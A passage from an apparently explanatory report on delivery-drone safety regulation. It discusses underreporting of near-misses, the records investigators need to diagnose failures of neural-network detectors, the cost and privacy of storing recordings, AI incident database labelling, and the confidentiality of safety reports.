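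All of these duties depend on somebody noticing the encounter, and when a drone fails to detect another aircraft, that may be only the other pilot. Even pilots who know about an incident often don't report it. Australian Aviation's *ATSB finds major gap in aerial firefighting incident reporting* (2026) describes a survey of 149 firefighting pilots. Of the 91 who had experienced an incident between 2017 and 2022, only 52 (57 per cent) said they had reported it. Firefighting is unusually demanding, and the pilots who answered may not be typical. But if the same reporting rate applied to drone encounters, and the other pilot spotted the drone in one of every five missed detections, the regulator would hear about only 11 in every 100.

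Regulators could get better figures by requiring companies to compare their detections with ADS-B broadcasts and include the results in monthly reports like the one UPS sends. For aircraft that do not broadcast, a ground radar could provide the same check on a sample of routes.

### What an investigator needs from a learned component

When ordinary software causes a crash, investigators can follow its commands back to the faulty code, and an engineer can correct it. In 2016 a Lockheed Martin Stalker drone lost its radio link over Victoria and should have flown home. ATSB's *Collision with terrain involving Lockheed Martin Stalker XE VTOL UAS* found that a coding error had produced a spurious command that kept the drone at full climbing power for 11 minutes. The current overheated the wiring until a soldered cable came loose, and the drone lost all power.

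A neural network may miss an aircraft even when its code contains no errors, so the investigator has to rerun the same network on the same images. If the network scored the aircraft just below its detection threshold for several seconds, the company may have set the threshold too high. A score near zero would suggest that the network had not learned to recognise that kind of aircraft. A high score would show that the detector worked and suggest that the fault was in the software that plans the drone's response.

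| Evidence needed | Closest existing duty | What the duty leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version, including its weights and threshold | UPS must keep configuration records for as long as its exemption lasts | The condition covers ground equipment and offboard software, and does not mention model weights |
| Sensor recordings | Operators must preserve existing recordings after an event that the NTSB must hear about | Nothing requires the drone to record its camera images or sounds |
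| Detection scores, including low ones | None specific to detection scores | A company may save only the aircraft that its system reported |
| Recent updates and their test results | UPS must manage changes to its ground systems through a process the FAA accepts | It need not keep the detector's scores before and after retraining |

Under the NTSB's preservation rule, an operator that has to report an event must keep all records about the aircraft's operation and maintenance, as well as internal documents about the event, until the agency releases them. The rule does not cover events that operators don't have to report, and operators cannot preserve data that the drone never stored. The published Tolleson narrative gives the first drone's heights, times and headings, but not what its cameras captured or its perception software detected.

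European rules may eventually go further. In its guidance, EASA asks developers to keep records for investigators, and the EU's AI Act calls for automatic event logs in high-risk systems, but neither yet binds drone operators. The other countries have no reporting duties specific to learned components.

Saving the recordings looks affordable. Four cameras, each recording 5 megabits a second, would generate about 2.25 gigabytes in a 15-minute flight. At Amazon's 6,000 flights a day, ten days of recordings would total 135 terabytes and fit on seven large hard disks. Saving only a short recording when an alarm goes off would cost less, but it would leave out the most important cases, in which the detector misses an aircraft and raises no alarm. The company should therefore keep all recordings for longer than a pilot's report normally takes to arrive.

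Privacy is a better objection to keeping drone recordings than cost, since delivery drones film people's gardens. A regulator could require companies to encrypt the recordings, delete them after a few weeks unless someone reports an event, and open them only for a safety inquiry. Model weights and detection scores contain far less personal information, so companies could keep those for years.

### When a database calls a crash an AI incident

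Public databases of AI incidents often cannot fill the gap left by confidential reports. One example is the OECD monitor's entry on the two drones that shut down over Oregon. Its AI-generated explanation classifies the event as an "AI Incident" on the premise that the drones are autonomous AI systems and on the grounds that a malfunction destroyed them, which is harm to property. It also lists the system's task as "Recognition/object detection".

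That reasoning does not depend on whether a learned component failed, and the NTSB did not find that one had. The entry also presents the disputed role of rain as fact. The monitor carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the OECD's official views, but a researcher who downloads its labels in bulk may never read it.

A broad label is useful for finding cases that deserve a closer look, but not for counting failures of learned software. The database could separate these uses by recording whether the machine contained a learned component, whether that component was active, and whether an investigator had found that it contributed to the accident. The Oregon crashes would be recorded as having no such finding.

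The Machine Record, a private register of robot accidents, is more careful about its evidence. Its entry on Huntington Woods states that it rests on press reports and links to no regulator or court document. It also describes the NTSB as "gathering information", which is more cautious than saying the agency has opened an investigation. However, four articles about the same crash may all rely on the same few statements from Amazon and the authorities.

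### How much to keep confidential

Regulators have good reason to keep some reports private, because they would probably hear about fewer problems without such protection. A pilot who admits a mistake may fear losing a job or a licence, and a company that reports a minor fault may get bad publicity that a less honest competitor avoids by staying quiet. European law limits the use of safety reports for punishment. Australia has a confidential scheme called REPCON alongside its mandatory one, according to the ATSB's website.

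When accident findings are kept secret, other companies can't learn from them. A crane put up after the morning survey endangers Wing's drones as much as Amazon's. Airlines for America, the US airlines' trade group, supported the NTSB's 2022 change partly because independent investigations would give the public more confidence. Anonymous summaries, like those from Britain's CHIRP programme, can pass on the lesson while protecting the people involved.

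There is less reason to keep a report confidential when it comes from a machine. Crews may stay silent if they fear losing their licences, but a detector produces scores either way. Companies still have an incentive to record less, so the regulator has to specify which data they must save. The regulator could then keep crew statements private while publishing the number of flights, strikes and aircraft the detector missed for each software release. Small operators might need to report quarterly totals so that nobody could identify a crew from a single event.

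Investigators could not study every crash in depth if drone delivery grew to the size Amazon plans. During the 2022 rulemaking, a US Interior Department official warned that more drone cases would cause delays at the NTSB, which already struggled with its workload. The NTSB could investigate every serious injury and a random sample of the smaller strikes, including some as minor as the one in Waco. The sample would show how often perception failures contribute to accidents, which a collection of the most dramatic crashes cannot.
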